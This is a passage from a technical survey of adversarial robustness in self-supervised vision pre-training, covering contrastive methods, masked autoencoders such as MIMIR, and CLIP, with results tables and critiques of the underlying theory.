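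The effect of the normalisation is even clearer with a frozen backbone. When Jiang and colleagues trained a final layer on clean images, the classifier had 79.8% clean and 30.3% robust accuracy with $b_{\text{adv}}$, but 91.0% clean and 0.2% robust accuracy with $b$. The convolutional weights were identical, so ACL in effect trains a robust and a non-robust network that share nearly all their weights, and loading $b$ instead of $b_{\text{adv}}$ gives the non-robust one.

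The gain was smaller in a larger network. On a WRN-34-10, dual-stream ACL raised robust accuracy from 55.5% to 56.7% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 85.1%.

### Results with few labels

Pre-training without labels should help most when labels are scarce. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave the network all of CIFAR-10's training images but only some of the labels, and proceeded in three steps:

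1. They pre-trained with ACL on all the images.
2. They fine-tuned a copy on the labelled images, without attacks, and used it to guess labels for the rest.
3. They returned to the weights from step 1 and trained adversarially on all the images with the true and guessed labels.

UAT++, an earlier semi-supervised method, is similar but has no pre-training. The figures are clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20, in per cent.

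| Labels available | UAT++ | With Selfie pre-training | With ACL pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.8 / 50.4 | 72.2 / 50.4 | 76.7 / 51.1 |
| 1% | 41.9 / 30.5 | 53.5 / 37.8 | 75.7 / 50.7 |

With 10% of the labels, ACL mainly improves clean accuracy. With 1%, or about 50 labels per class, it improves both clean and robust accuracy by more than 20 points over UAT++. Most of this gain comes from more accurate pseudo-labels. At 1%, 86.7% of ACL's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 46.8% for Selfie and 37.7% for UAT++, and adversarial training can't do well on labels that are mostly wrong.

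Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, repeated the 1%-label test for ACL with AutoAttack and got 45.7% robust accuracy. Their supervised adversarial training with every label reached 46.2%, with clean accuracy about 10 points higher. ACL helps much more when labels are this scarce than when the network has all of them.

### Why robustness fades between the two stages

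Adversarial contrastive pre-training teaches a network to recognise individual images under attack, whereas a classifier has to sort images into classes. Fan and colleagues argue that because of this mismatch, robustness declines when the task changes, even if the images stay the same.

In contrastive learning, a perturbation that makes a photograph of one dog look like another dog to the network raises the loss, so the network learns to resist it, even though a classifier would still label the image "dog". The loss gives no special weight to a perturbation that makes the dog look like a cat, because the contrastive task treats the cat as just another image. Some of the resulting robustness is therefore useless for classification, while the boundary between dogs and cats may remain vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues similarly explain the weakness of ordinary contrastive models by arguing that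 pushing dogs apart leaves some of them close to other classes.

Full adversarial fine-tuning can correct the decision boundary, but it takes a lot of compute. Fan and colleagues wanted a backbone robust enough for ordinary linear probing, which needs no attacks. Their method, AdvCL, adds two things to the contrastive loss.

AdvCL's first addition is a high-frequency view of the image. A Fourier transform separates an image into gradual changes, such as those across a blue sky, and rapid ones, such as edges and fine texture. AdvCL removes the gradual changes and uses what remains, $x_h$, as another view. The reasoning is that attackers tend to make their changes at high frequencies, and that networks also rely on these frequencies to generalise.

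The second addition is a set of pseudo-labels. An existing network computes a representation of every training image, and K-means clustering divides the representations into $K$ groups. The group number $c$ then serves as a class label. A cluster of mostly dogs won't match the true class exactly, but it gives the network a reason to treat dogs alike. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\max_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{CL}}\big(t(x),\,t'(x),\,x+\delta,\,x_h\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\max_{\delta'}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(g(x+\delta')),\,c\big),$$

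where the contrastive loss now covers every pair among the four views, $h$ is a temporary final layer for the clusters, and both perturbations stay within the budget. AdvCL averages the clustering loss over several values of $K$, from 2 to 500, since the true number of classes may be unknown.

AdvCL benefits more from attacking the original image $x$ instead of an augmented view than from adding either the high-frequency view or the pseudo-labels. In linear-probing tests under PGD-20, attacking the original image raised robust accuracy from 43.5% to 50.2%. The high-frequency view then added only 0.3 points. Leaving out the pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 3.1.

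### Linear probing and full fine-tuning under AutoAttack

Fan and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack (AA) at 8/255. Linear probing used clean images, and full fine-tuning used adversarial ones.

| Adversarial pre-training | Linear: clean | Linear: AA | Full: clean | Full: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.8 | 42.2 | 79.9 | 46.2 |
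| Three pretext tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 78.3 | 16.1 | 81.2 | 48.1 |
| RoCL | 79.9 | 28.4 | 81.0 | 47.9 |
| ACL | 77.9 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 49.3 |
| AdvCL | 80.9 | 42.6 | 83.6 | 49.8 |

The label-free methods range from 16% to 43% robust accuracy with linear probing, but they are all within two points of each other after full adversarial fine-tuning. The choice of method therefore matters much more when adversarial fine-tuning isn't feasible.

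The pattern was similar when Fan and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on STL-10. AdvCL beat supervised adversarial pre-training by 3.5 points under AutoAttack with linear probing and by 1.6 points with full fine-tuning. RoCL was worse than supervised pre-training in both tests.

AdvCL's main version gets pseudo-labels from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so it indirectly uses far more data than its competitors. When Luo and colleagues replaced this network with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, AdvCL's linear-probing accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.6% to 37.5%, about the same as ACL's. Fan and colleagues had made nearly the same substitution and found almost no loss under PGD-20. The different attacks can't fully explain the disagreement, because clean accuracy also fell to 73.2% in Luo's test but stayed at 80.3% in Fan's. Details of the training or clustering probably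 differed.

### Why strong augmentation helps and hurts

The gain from attacking the original image suggests that augmentation and attack interfere with each other. Contrastive learning uses much stronger augmentation than supervised adversarial training, which on CIFAR-10 usually just shifts and flips the image. A contrastive view may be an enlarged crop of a tenth of the image, with the colours altered or removed.

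Ordinary contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to group images by class. The loss doesn't directly pull two different dogs together, but if a crop of one shows brown fur and a crop of the other shows similar fur, the two crops look nearly the same and must get similar representations. The loss also ties each crop to the other views of its own dog, so the overlap pulls the two dogs together. With weak augmentation, views of different dogs rarely overlap and the classes don't form.

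Luo and colleagues identify two ways strong augmentation harms robustness. One is that the network learns to resist attacks on images that look unlike the test images. Strong augmentation put the training images six times as far from the test images as the usual supervised augmentation did, by a standard statistical measure of the distance between datasets.

The other problem is that aggressive cropping can make classes impossible to separate. Suppose two images of different classes differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel. The image halfway between them is within 8/255 of both, so an attacker allowed changes of that size can turn either one into it, and no classifier can label it correctly in both cases. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are further apart than this with ordinary augmentation, but after aggressive cropping, a white patch of an aeroplane can be identical to a white patch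 of a truck.

Moderate augmentation does not close the gap with supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues defined an augmentation strength $s$ from 0 (only flipping) to 1 (the full contrastive recipe). The best fixed setting for ACL, around $s = 0.5$, gave 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 46.2% for supervised adversarial training.

Strong augmentation can improve robustness, as Singh and colleagues found when they adversarially trained a pre-trained ConvNeXt on ImageNet. But they trained with true labels, so they didn't depend on overlapping crops to form the classes, and they used different augmentation operations.

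### DynACL

DynACL, the remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during pre-training:

$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \Big\rfloor\cdot\frac{K}{T}.$$

Here $t$ is the epoch, $T$ the total number of epochs and $K$ the number of epochs between changes. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $K = 50$, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs and ends at 0.05. The early epochs form the classes, and the later ones build robustness on images that resemble the test set. The loss is ACL's dual-stream loss, but during training the clean pair's weight falls from 1 to about 0.4 and the attacked pair's rises from 1 to about 1.6.

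DynACL++, an extended version, adds a short stage to handle the change of task. It clusters the images using the clean half of the network, trains a final layer to predict each image's cluster, and then adversarially trains the whole network on the same labels for a few epochs. Like AdvCL, it uses pseudo-labels, but it gets them from its own backbone and uses them only at the end.

The table gives Luo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, in the same form as before.

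| Adversarial pre-training | Linear: clean | Linear: AA | Full: clean | Full: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.4 | 46.2 | 80.2 | 49.0 |
| RoCL | 77.9 | 26.1 | 78.5 | 45.0 |
| ACL | 79.3 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 49.5 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet pseudo-labels | 80.9 | 42.6 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| DynACL | 77.4 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 50.5 |
| DynACL++ | 79.8 | 46.5 | 81.9 | 50.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from weakening the augmentation. With linear probing, DynACL is 7.4 points more robust than ACL, and the clustering stage adds another 1.4 points.

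Luo and colleagues present DynACL++ as the first label-free method to beat supervised adversarial training. The margin is 0.2 points, less than the sampling error of about 0.5 on 10,000 test images, so the two are effectively tied, and the supervised network has much higher clean accuracy. The claim to be first also depends on the baseline, because AdvCL had already slightly outperformed the supervised network in Fan and colleagues' tests, where that network was 4 points less robust than in Luo and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, supervised training remains ahead, with 23.3% against 20.1%. On STL-10, DynACL++ is far ahead, with 47.2% against 29.2%, presumably because that dataset has only 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones.

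With full fine-tuning, the benefit of label-free pre-training falls to 0.5 points for ACL and 1.6 for DynACL when measured against the better supervised baseline. These gains are small for 1,000 epochs of adversarial pre-training, though a developer can reuse the backbone for other tasks.

DynACL seems to avoid robust overfitting. Its robust test accuracy was still rising after 2,000 epochs of pre-training, while the robust test accuracy of supervised adversarial training peaked around epoch 100 and eventually fell by 12 points. If that holds more widely, label-free training could benefit from long runs that would make a supervised network less robust.

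### DeACL and larger models

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (DeACL) avoids much of the conflict by separating representation learning from robustness training. It starts with ordinary contrastive pre-training, which can use strong augmentation and needs no attacks. It then trains a second network to match the first network's representations while resisting perturbations. This is a form of distillation, in which one network trains on another's outputs instead of labels.

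*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) writes the loss for a robust backbone $g_R$ and an ordinary backbone $g$ as

$$L = d\big(g_R(x),\,g(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(g_R(x_{\text{adv}}),\,g_R(x)\big), \qquad \gamma = 2,$$

where $d$ compares two representations using cosine similarity. The first term keeps the useful features of the ordinary backbone. The second makes the representation of an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ match that of the clean one, much as TRADES does for class probabilities.

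The original DeACL paper, *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022), claims state-of-the-art robustness with much less training, and attributes this to the ability to configure the two stages independently. The 2024 benchmark uses DeACL partly to save compute, since adversarially training a modern backbone from scratch takes so much.

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) examines whether using many crops of each image can make up for fewer epochs, and whether the "free" adversarial training method of Shafahi and colleagues, which reuses gradients to reduce computation, works without labels.

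The tests of RoCL, ACL, AdvCL and DynACL described above used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, so they don't show whether adversarial contrastive pre-training works at ImageNet scale. Fan and colleagues left very large datasets and models to future work. DeACL may be the easiest of these methods to scale up, because an existing pre-trained backbone can replace its first stage.

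## Masked autoencoding before adversarial training

Masked autoencoders (MAEs) need no labels, and their encoders process only a quarter of each image during pre-training, so they can be trained on datasets as large as ImageNet with moderate compute. MAE weights can be a better starting point for adversarial training than ordinary supervised weights, even though the MAE model was the easiest to attack of the five that Huang and colleagues compared after ordinary fine-tuning.

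### How MAE pre-training works

For an image of 224×224 pixels, one step of MAE pre-training goes as follows:

1. The program hides 147 of the image's 196 patches, chosen at random.
2. It converts each of the 49 visible patches into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a positional embedding, which encodes the patch's place in the image.
3. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes these 49 tokens.
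4. The program fills the 147 gaps with copies of a single learned "mask token", each with the positional embedding of its gap.
5. The decoder processes all 196 tokens and predicts the hidden pixels.
6. The program updates both networks to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

The encoder receives all 196 patches only in fine-tuning. Hiding patches in pre-training saves a lot of computation because a transformer's attention layers compare every token with every other. They make a sixteenth of the comparisons when they receive a quarter of the tokens.

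### Why ordinary MAE models are easy to attack

The network has to recognise that there is a dog to predict its hidden middle, but it also has to predict the fur. Squared error penalises every wrong pixel, including details that don't help identify the animal. Huang and colleagues argue that MAE models therefore rely too much on medium and high frequencies, which carry texture and fine detail. Adversarial perturbations of natural images mostly lie in the same frequencies. BEiT and PeCo, which predict visual codes instead of pixels, were more robust than the MAE model.

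Two measurements support this explanation. When Huang and colleagues removed the higher frequencies from ImageNet images, the MAE model lost more accuracy than the others. They also computed the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each frequency and found that the MAE model was more sensitive to the medium and high frequencies.

These measurements are only correlations, and BEiT and PeCo differ from MAE in other ways. Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding a perceptual loss to the MAE objective. This loss compares the original and reconstructed images using the internal features of a small pre-trained transformer. At a budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD-20 and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, without lowering clean accuracy. The prediction target evidently matters, although the small transformer also brings in knowledge from its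 own pre-training.

The proposed defence leaves the MAE model's weights unchanged. It divides the training images into 1,000 clusters and learns a pattern, or prompt, for each cluster. At test time, it adds the prompt of the nearest cluster to the image's medium and high frequencies, then combines the predictions for the original and prompted images. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy rises to 69.3% under PGD but only to 15.9% under AutoAttack. Prompts restricted to the lower frequencies barely help, which fits the explanation.

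The large gap between the attacks suggests that PGD missed most of the adversarial examples. One obstacle is that gradients can't pass through the choice of the nearest cluster. With a version that let them through, accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. The defence therefore gives limited protection even at this small budget.

Some of the weakness may arise during fine-tuning. Attacks changed the features of the three masked models by similar amounts until the last three layers, where the MAE model's features changed much more. Huang and colleagues suggest that these layers have to change most when the task switches from predicting pixels to recognising classes. If so, adversarial fine-tuning might prevent some of the weakness.

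Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) found in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* that MAE models classify well even when images are blurred or partly covered. This later result seems to conflict with the frequency explanation because blurring removes high frequencies, but a model can cope well with moderate blur and still lose more accuracy than its competitors.

### How MIMIR adds an attack

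Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, attack the images during masked pre-training. The network receives attacked patches and has to reconstruct the clean image. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It adds random noise to the images, hides 75% of the patches and runs the autoencoder.
2. It takes one gradient step that changes the visible patches to raise the reconstruction error, within a budget of 8/255. Changing the hidden patches would have no effect, because the encoder never receives them.
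3. The encoder turns the attacked visible patches into a representation $z$, from which the decoder predicts an image $x_{\text{re}}$.
4. The program updates both networks to reduce

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\,x_{\text{re}}) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\,z).$$

The first term is the mean squared error against the clean image $x$. If the target were the attacked image, the encoder would have to preserve the perturbation to reproduce it. The second term penalises mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is meant to make the encoder discard information about the attacked image that the reconstruction doesn't need.

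Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so Xu and colleagues use a substitute called the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $N$ images, it is

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_X H K_Z H\big).$$

The matrix $K_X$ contains the similarity between every pair of attacked images, $K_Z$ contains the similarity between every pair of representations, and $H$ subtracts averages. HSIC is high when similar images also have similar representations. The penalty is weighted by $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

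After 800 epochs of pre-training, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, add a new classification layer and adversarially fine-tune the whole network. Adversarial fine-tuning is essential, because a ViT-S fine-tuned on unattacked ImageNet images instead kept 0.2% accuracy under PGD, almost as little as an ordinary MAE model. Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they used four-step PGD attacks during MAE pre-training but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. Accuracy at 1/255 rose to 8.4% under PGD-20 but stayed at 0.0% under AutoAttack.

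### What the starting weights contribute on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S from several initialisations, each time with 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training. "Adversarial MAE" is MIMIR without the mutual-information penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Pre-training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Ordinary supervised | 67.04 | 33.70 |
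| Ordinary MAE | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| Adversarial MAE | 68.24 | 19.32 |
| MIMIR | 71.02 | 37.22 |

Ordinary MAE is a better start than ordinary supervised pre-training on both measures. Vulnerability after ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't predict how well a backbone will do after adversarial fine-tuning. Starting from MIMIR instead of ordinary MAE raises robust accuracy by another 1.6 points. Each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the order of neighbouring rows is less certain than the gap between the first row and the last. The network in the first row also had much less training in total.

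Adversarial MAE's robust accuracy was only 19.32% because the model catastrophically overfit to the one-step attack used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with two-step PGD raised it to 36.90%. MIMIR reached 38.16% with two-step PGD, so the penalty seems to add about 1.3 points. MIMIR also avoided catastrophic overfitting with one-step training, but the ablation is too small to show that the penalty prevented it.

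The attack's contribution is harder to measure because the ablation has no result for ordinary MAE with two-step fine-tuning. MIMIR gained 0.9 points from the second step. If ordinary MAE gained about the same, it would reach roughly 36.6%, nearly level with adversarial MAE.

Xu and colleagues then improved the fine-tuning, starting from MIMIR weights each time.

| Adversarial fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
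|---|---|---|
| One-step PGD, 100 epochs | 71.02 | 37.22 |
| Two-step PGD, 100 epochs | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| Two-step APGD, 100 epochs | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| Two-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00 | 46.10 |

These changes added 8.9 points, more than the 5.8 gained earlier by replacing random weights with MIMIR weights. The final 46.10% therefore cannot be attributed to masked pre-training alone.

### Other architectures and kinds of shift

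Singh and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison at this level because they used the same training attack and number of epochs. Their ViT-S, starting from ordinary supervised weights, reached 44.0%, about 2 points less than MIMIR. The table also compares other networks. The earlier results for the two Swin transformers come from Liu, Dong and colleagues' robustness study, and the other earlier results come from Singh and colleagues. Ranges cover versions with and without masked pre-training of the ConvStem.

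| Network | Earlier result, AutoAttack | MIMIR, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| ViT-B | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 48.1 | 48.1–48.4 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.7 | 54.0–55.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| Swin-B | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Swin-L | 59.6 | 59.7 |

MIMIR's advantage nearly disappears outside the two plain vision transformers, although the Swin models needed less adversarial fine-tuning than their competitors (150 and 100 epochs instead of 300). A plain transformer has to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, while convolutions and Swin's local windows build this in. Masked reconstruction may teach plain transformers some of what is built into the other networks, but the results in the table aren't enough to confirm this. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that SimMIM, another masked method, had no clear advantage over random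 weights even when it used ImageNet-21k.

MIMIR was also more accurate than Singh and colleagues' plain transformers on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 48.8% for ViT-S and from 53.7% to 57.1% for ViT-B, while clean accuracy rose by about 2 points. But all of these models were adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show whether MIMIR handles corruptions better than an ordinary MAE model.

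Under $\ell_2$ AutoAttack with a budget of 2, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 49.1% for ViT-S and from 52.1% to 56.7% for ViT-B. Singh and colleagues' plain ViT-S was unusually weak against $\ell_2$ attacks, which may explain why the smaller network gained more.

### Large gains on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, a ViT-S trained adversarially from random weights for 300 epochs reached 75.4% clean accuracy and 26.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A ViT-S pre-trained with MIMIR and then adversarially fine-tuned for 100 epochs reached 88.1% and 53.2%. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other adversarial training methods, including TRADES, and MIMIR improved robust accuracy by at least 14 points each time.

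Most of the gain comes from masked pre-training in general. The table compares MIMIR with ordinary MAE, both fine-tuned with ten-step PGD and tested with AutoAttack (AA).

| Network | MAE: clean | MAE: AA | MIMIR: clean | MIMIR: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 79.9 | 44.3 | 84.8 | 53.0 |
| ViT-S | 86.0 | 50.5 | 88.1 | 53.2 |
| ViT-B | 88.9 | 52.4 | 89.3 | 54.6 |

For ViT-S, ordinary MAE provides 24.3 points of the 27.0-point gain in robust accuracy. Mo and colleagues had found that a randomly initialised transformer struggles to fit even the attacked training images of CIFAR-10, which explains why almost any reasonable starting point helps so much.

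MIMIR's advantage over MAE is largest for ViT-T, the smallest network, but ViT-T's results depend heavily on the learning rate. In a separate test with 50 epochs of fine-tuning, raising the base learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.1 increased MIMIR's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.5% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 47.6% to 50.4%. A less suitable learning rate for MAE could therefore account for part of the difference. The CIFAR-10 experiments use 5 million images from a generative model as well as the 50,000 real ones, so these figures are not comparable with results from the real images alone.

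Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that raises the mutual-information penalty along with the classification loss. Accuracy under this attack was less than 0.4 points lower than under PGD-20. This is weak evidence of robustness, and the AutoAttack results are a better test, because the finished classifier does not use the penalty and targeting it gives an attacker little advantage.

### Does the information theory explain the gains?

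Xu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for penalising $I(x+\delta, z)$. The first concerns a classifier $F$ trained on clean images. Let $p$ be the probability that $F$ gives an attacked image and its reconstruction different labels. If the attack fools $F$ and the autoencoder removes the perturbation, the labels should differ, so Xu and colleagues want $p$ to be high. With $C$ classes, Fano's inequality gives

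$$H\big(F(x+\delta)\big) - H_b(p) - p\log_2(C-1) \;\le\; I(x+\delta,\,z).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. For ten equally common classes, the left-hand side falls from 3.32 bits at $p=0$ to zero at $p=0.9$, so the two labels must differ often when mutual information is low.

The inequality is correct, but different labels don't necessarily mean the autoencoder has repaired the image. If the encoder discarded everything, the reconstruction would be unrelated to the image, and the labels would still differ nine times out of ten.

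A good defence doesn't need low mutual information either. Suppose an attack always turns class 1 into class 2, class 2 into class 3, and so on, with class 10 becoming class 1, and the representation records only the class of the attacked image. If the decoder has learned to reverse the shift, every reconstruction has the correct class and $p$ is 1, but the mutual information is 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten classes. This exceeds the approximate upper bound that Xu and colleagues derive, $H(F(x+\delta)) - 2p$, which is 1.32 bits here. The bound fails because it relies on an inequality for the best possible guess of one label from the other, while $p$ only measures how often the labels differ.

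The second reason is that the penalty should remove information about the perturbation and leave the image alone. For an image and perturbation that are independent, Xu and colleagues write

$$I(x+\delta,\,z) = I(x,\,z) + I(\delta,\,z).$$

Reconstruction training keeps $I(x,z)$ high, so lowering the left-hand side should lower $I(\delta,z)$. But the equation is false in general. Let $x$ and $\delta$ be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1, and let $z = x+\delta$. Then $z$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼:

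- Knowing $x+\delta$ determines $z$, whose uncertainty is 1.5 bits, so $I(x+\delta,z) = 1.5$.
- Knowing $x$ leaves one bit of uncertainty about $z$, so $I(x,z) = 0.5$.
- By symmetry, $I(\delta,z) = 0.5$.

The right-hand side is therefore 1.0 bit, not 1.5. A correct version exists if $z$ depends on the image and perturbation only through their sum:

$$I(x+\delta,\,z) = I(x,\,z) + I(\delta,\,z \mid x).$$

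The last term is the information $z$ carries about the perturbation once the image is known. In the example it is 1 bit, which gives the right total. This version doesn't require independence, and part of the argument still holds under it. If the penalty lowers the total while $I(x,z)$ stays the same, $z$ must carry less information about the perturbation.

However, PGD computes its perturbation from the image. If the image determined the perturbation completely, the last term would be zero for every encoder, however vulnerable, and the penalty could only remove information about the image. The random noise at the start of MIMIR's attack leaves some uncertainty about the perturbation, but nobody has shown that this is enough for the argument to hold. Xu and colleagues call the independence assumption mild for universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, but MIMIR doesn't train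 on those.

The experiments support a simpler explanation, that reconstructing clean images from attacked ones trains the encoder to use features that survive the attack, with or without a penalty. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately with a ViT-T on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning for 50 epochs with ten-step PGD.

| Pre-training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAE | 69.0 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial MAE, one-step attack | 74.7 | 46.3 |
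| Adversarial MAE, ten-step attack | 74.0 | 45.8 |
| MIMIR | 76.3 | 47.6 |

Attacking the input accounts for 4.0 of the 5.3 points gained in robust accuracy, and one attack step is enough. The penalty adds the other 1.3 points, but only when well tuned. Xu and colleagues tried HSIC and another estimate of mutual information, each at three strengths, and four of the six combinations were less robust than adversarial MAE with no penalty.

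### AEMIM and AdPE, which aim at clean accuracy

Adversarial attacks can also make the pretext task harder so that the network learns better features for ordinary use. For this purpose, *AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to reconstruct each image twice, once from its clean patches and once from attacked ones, with equal weight on the two losses. As in Adversarial Contrastive Learning, clean and attacked images have separate normalisation layers, and the developer discards those for attacked images after pre-training.

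The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the encoder's representation furthest from the clean one, using two steps of PGD and a budget of 2. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the reconstruction error instead, that error became much lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and the network learned the clean task less well. They attribute this to the attack interfering too strongly with the main task.

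Another possibility is that the network uses the perturbation of the visible patches to infer the hidden pixels. The perturbation can carry information about these pixels because the gradient of the reconstruction error depends on them. The same could happen in MIMIR, which attacks the reconstruction error, but neither paper tests this.

AEMIM gave the following results for a ViT-B after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. All are percentages except the corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

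| Pre-training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, 800 epochs | 83.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 51.9 |
| MAE, 1,600 epochs | 83.6 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| AEMIM, 800 epochs | 83.8 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 36.5 | 49.3 |

AEMIM takes about 2.3 times as long per epoch as MAE, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The gain on ImageNet-A is expected, given the higher accuracy on ImageNet. The improvements of about 2 points on renditions, sketches and corruptions are more interesting, because doubling MAE pre-training hardly changed those results.

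The gain under attack is small. At a perturbation budget of about 0.5/255, AEMIM kept 16.0% accuracy under PGD-20, and MAE pre-trained for 1,600 epochs kept 11.9%. Both accuracies are far below those of adversarially trained models and would probably be lower still under AutoAttack.

*AdPE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the positional embeddings rather than the pixels. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a network can fill many gaps by continuing the texture next to them. AdPE perturbs the positions of the hidden patches to raise the reconstruction error, which makes this shortcut less reliable and should make the network use more of the image. It updates the perturbation and the weights in the same pass, so it adds less than 1.5% to the training time.

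With 1,600 epochs of pre-training, AdPE raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B from 83.6% to 84.1%. On an improved baseline that uses several small crops of each image, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 84.4%. AdPE also helped in Wang and colleagues' tests of transfer to object detection and segmentation. These results don't measure robust accuracy, and AdPE perturbs positions, which an attacker can't do through an image file.

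Wang and colleagues also tried attacking the pixels with FGSM during masked pre-training, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points at all three budgets they tested. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that MIMIR raised a ViT-B's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 82.9% to 83.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Pixel attacks therefore don't reliably improve clean accuracy. AEMIM's clean branch may make them less likely to reduce it, but the two papers used different baselines and training recipes, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

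### Separate encoders and pre-processors

Another way to protect clean accuracy is to use separate networks for clean and attacked images. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble*, pre-train two encoders, one on masked clean images and the other on masked attacked versions of them. A shared decoder reconstructs both, and a contrastive loss keeps the two representations of each image similar. Lin and colleagues then freeze the encoders and train a final layer on a mixture of their representations. A detector network estimates whether the input is clean and sets the proportions of the mixture.

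This gave 90.3% clean and 49.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The abstract doesn't specify the attack used to measure robust accuracy, so the result can't be compared directly with MIMIR's AutoAttack results. An attacker can also target the detector, since a perturbed image that it classifies as clean goes to the less robust encoder.

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) avoids robust pre-training by putting a pre-processor, itself a modified MAE, in front of a large ordinary MAE model. The large model stays frozen for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and gets ordinary fine-tuning for CIFAR-100 and SVHN. One experiment also includes an adversarially fine-tuned MAE model, which the researchers expected to be the most robust baseline. A pre-processor could save developers from adversarially training the large model, but a white-box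 test has to attack both networks together, because a perturbation that works on the large model alone may fail after passing through the pre-processor.

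## Image-text models such as CLIP

Training on captioned images makes CLIP unusually accurate on sketches and other natural distribution shifts, but gives it almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. CLIP doesn't need a new final layer for each classification task, so a developer could adversarially fine-tune its image encoder once and use the result for many tasks. It is difficult to make the encoder robust without destroying what it learned from 400 million captioned images.

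### One encoder, many uses

In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares an image $x$ with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle". With $u_k$ for the text encoder's representation, or embedding, of the caption for class $k$, and $g(x)$ for the image encoder's embedding of the image, the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\,u_k\big) = \frac{g(x)^\top u_k}{\|g(x)\|_2\,\|u_k\|_2},$$

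and CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. The text embeddings act as the weights of a final layer, so an attacker can follow gradients to the pixels as with any other classifier.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on 13 datasets. Its average accuracy fell from 73.1% on clean images to 0.0% under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, found that the smaller ViT-B/32's average accuracy on 14 datasets also fell, from 62.0% to 0.05%, under AutoAttack at only 1/255.

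The same weakness affects systems built on CLIP. The multimodal language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, with its weights frozen, to a language model so that it can describe images and answer questions about them. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed photographs by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the perturbed photographs to LLaVA, which has a different language model. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 115.5 to 25.5.

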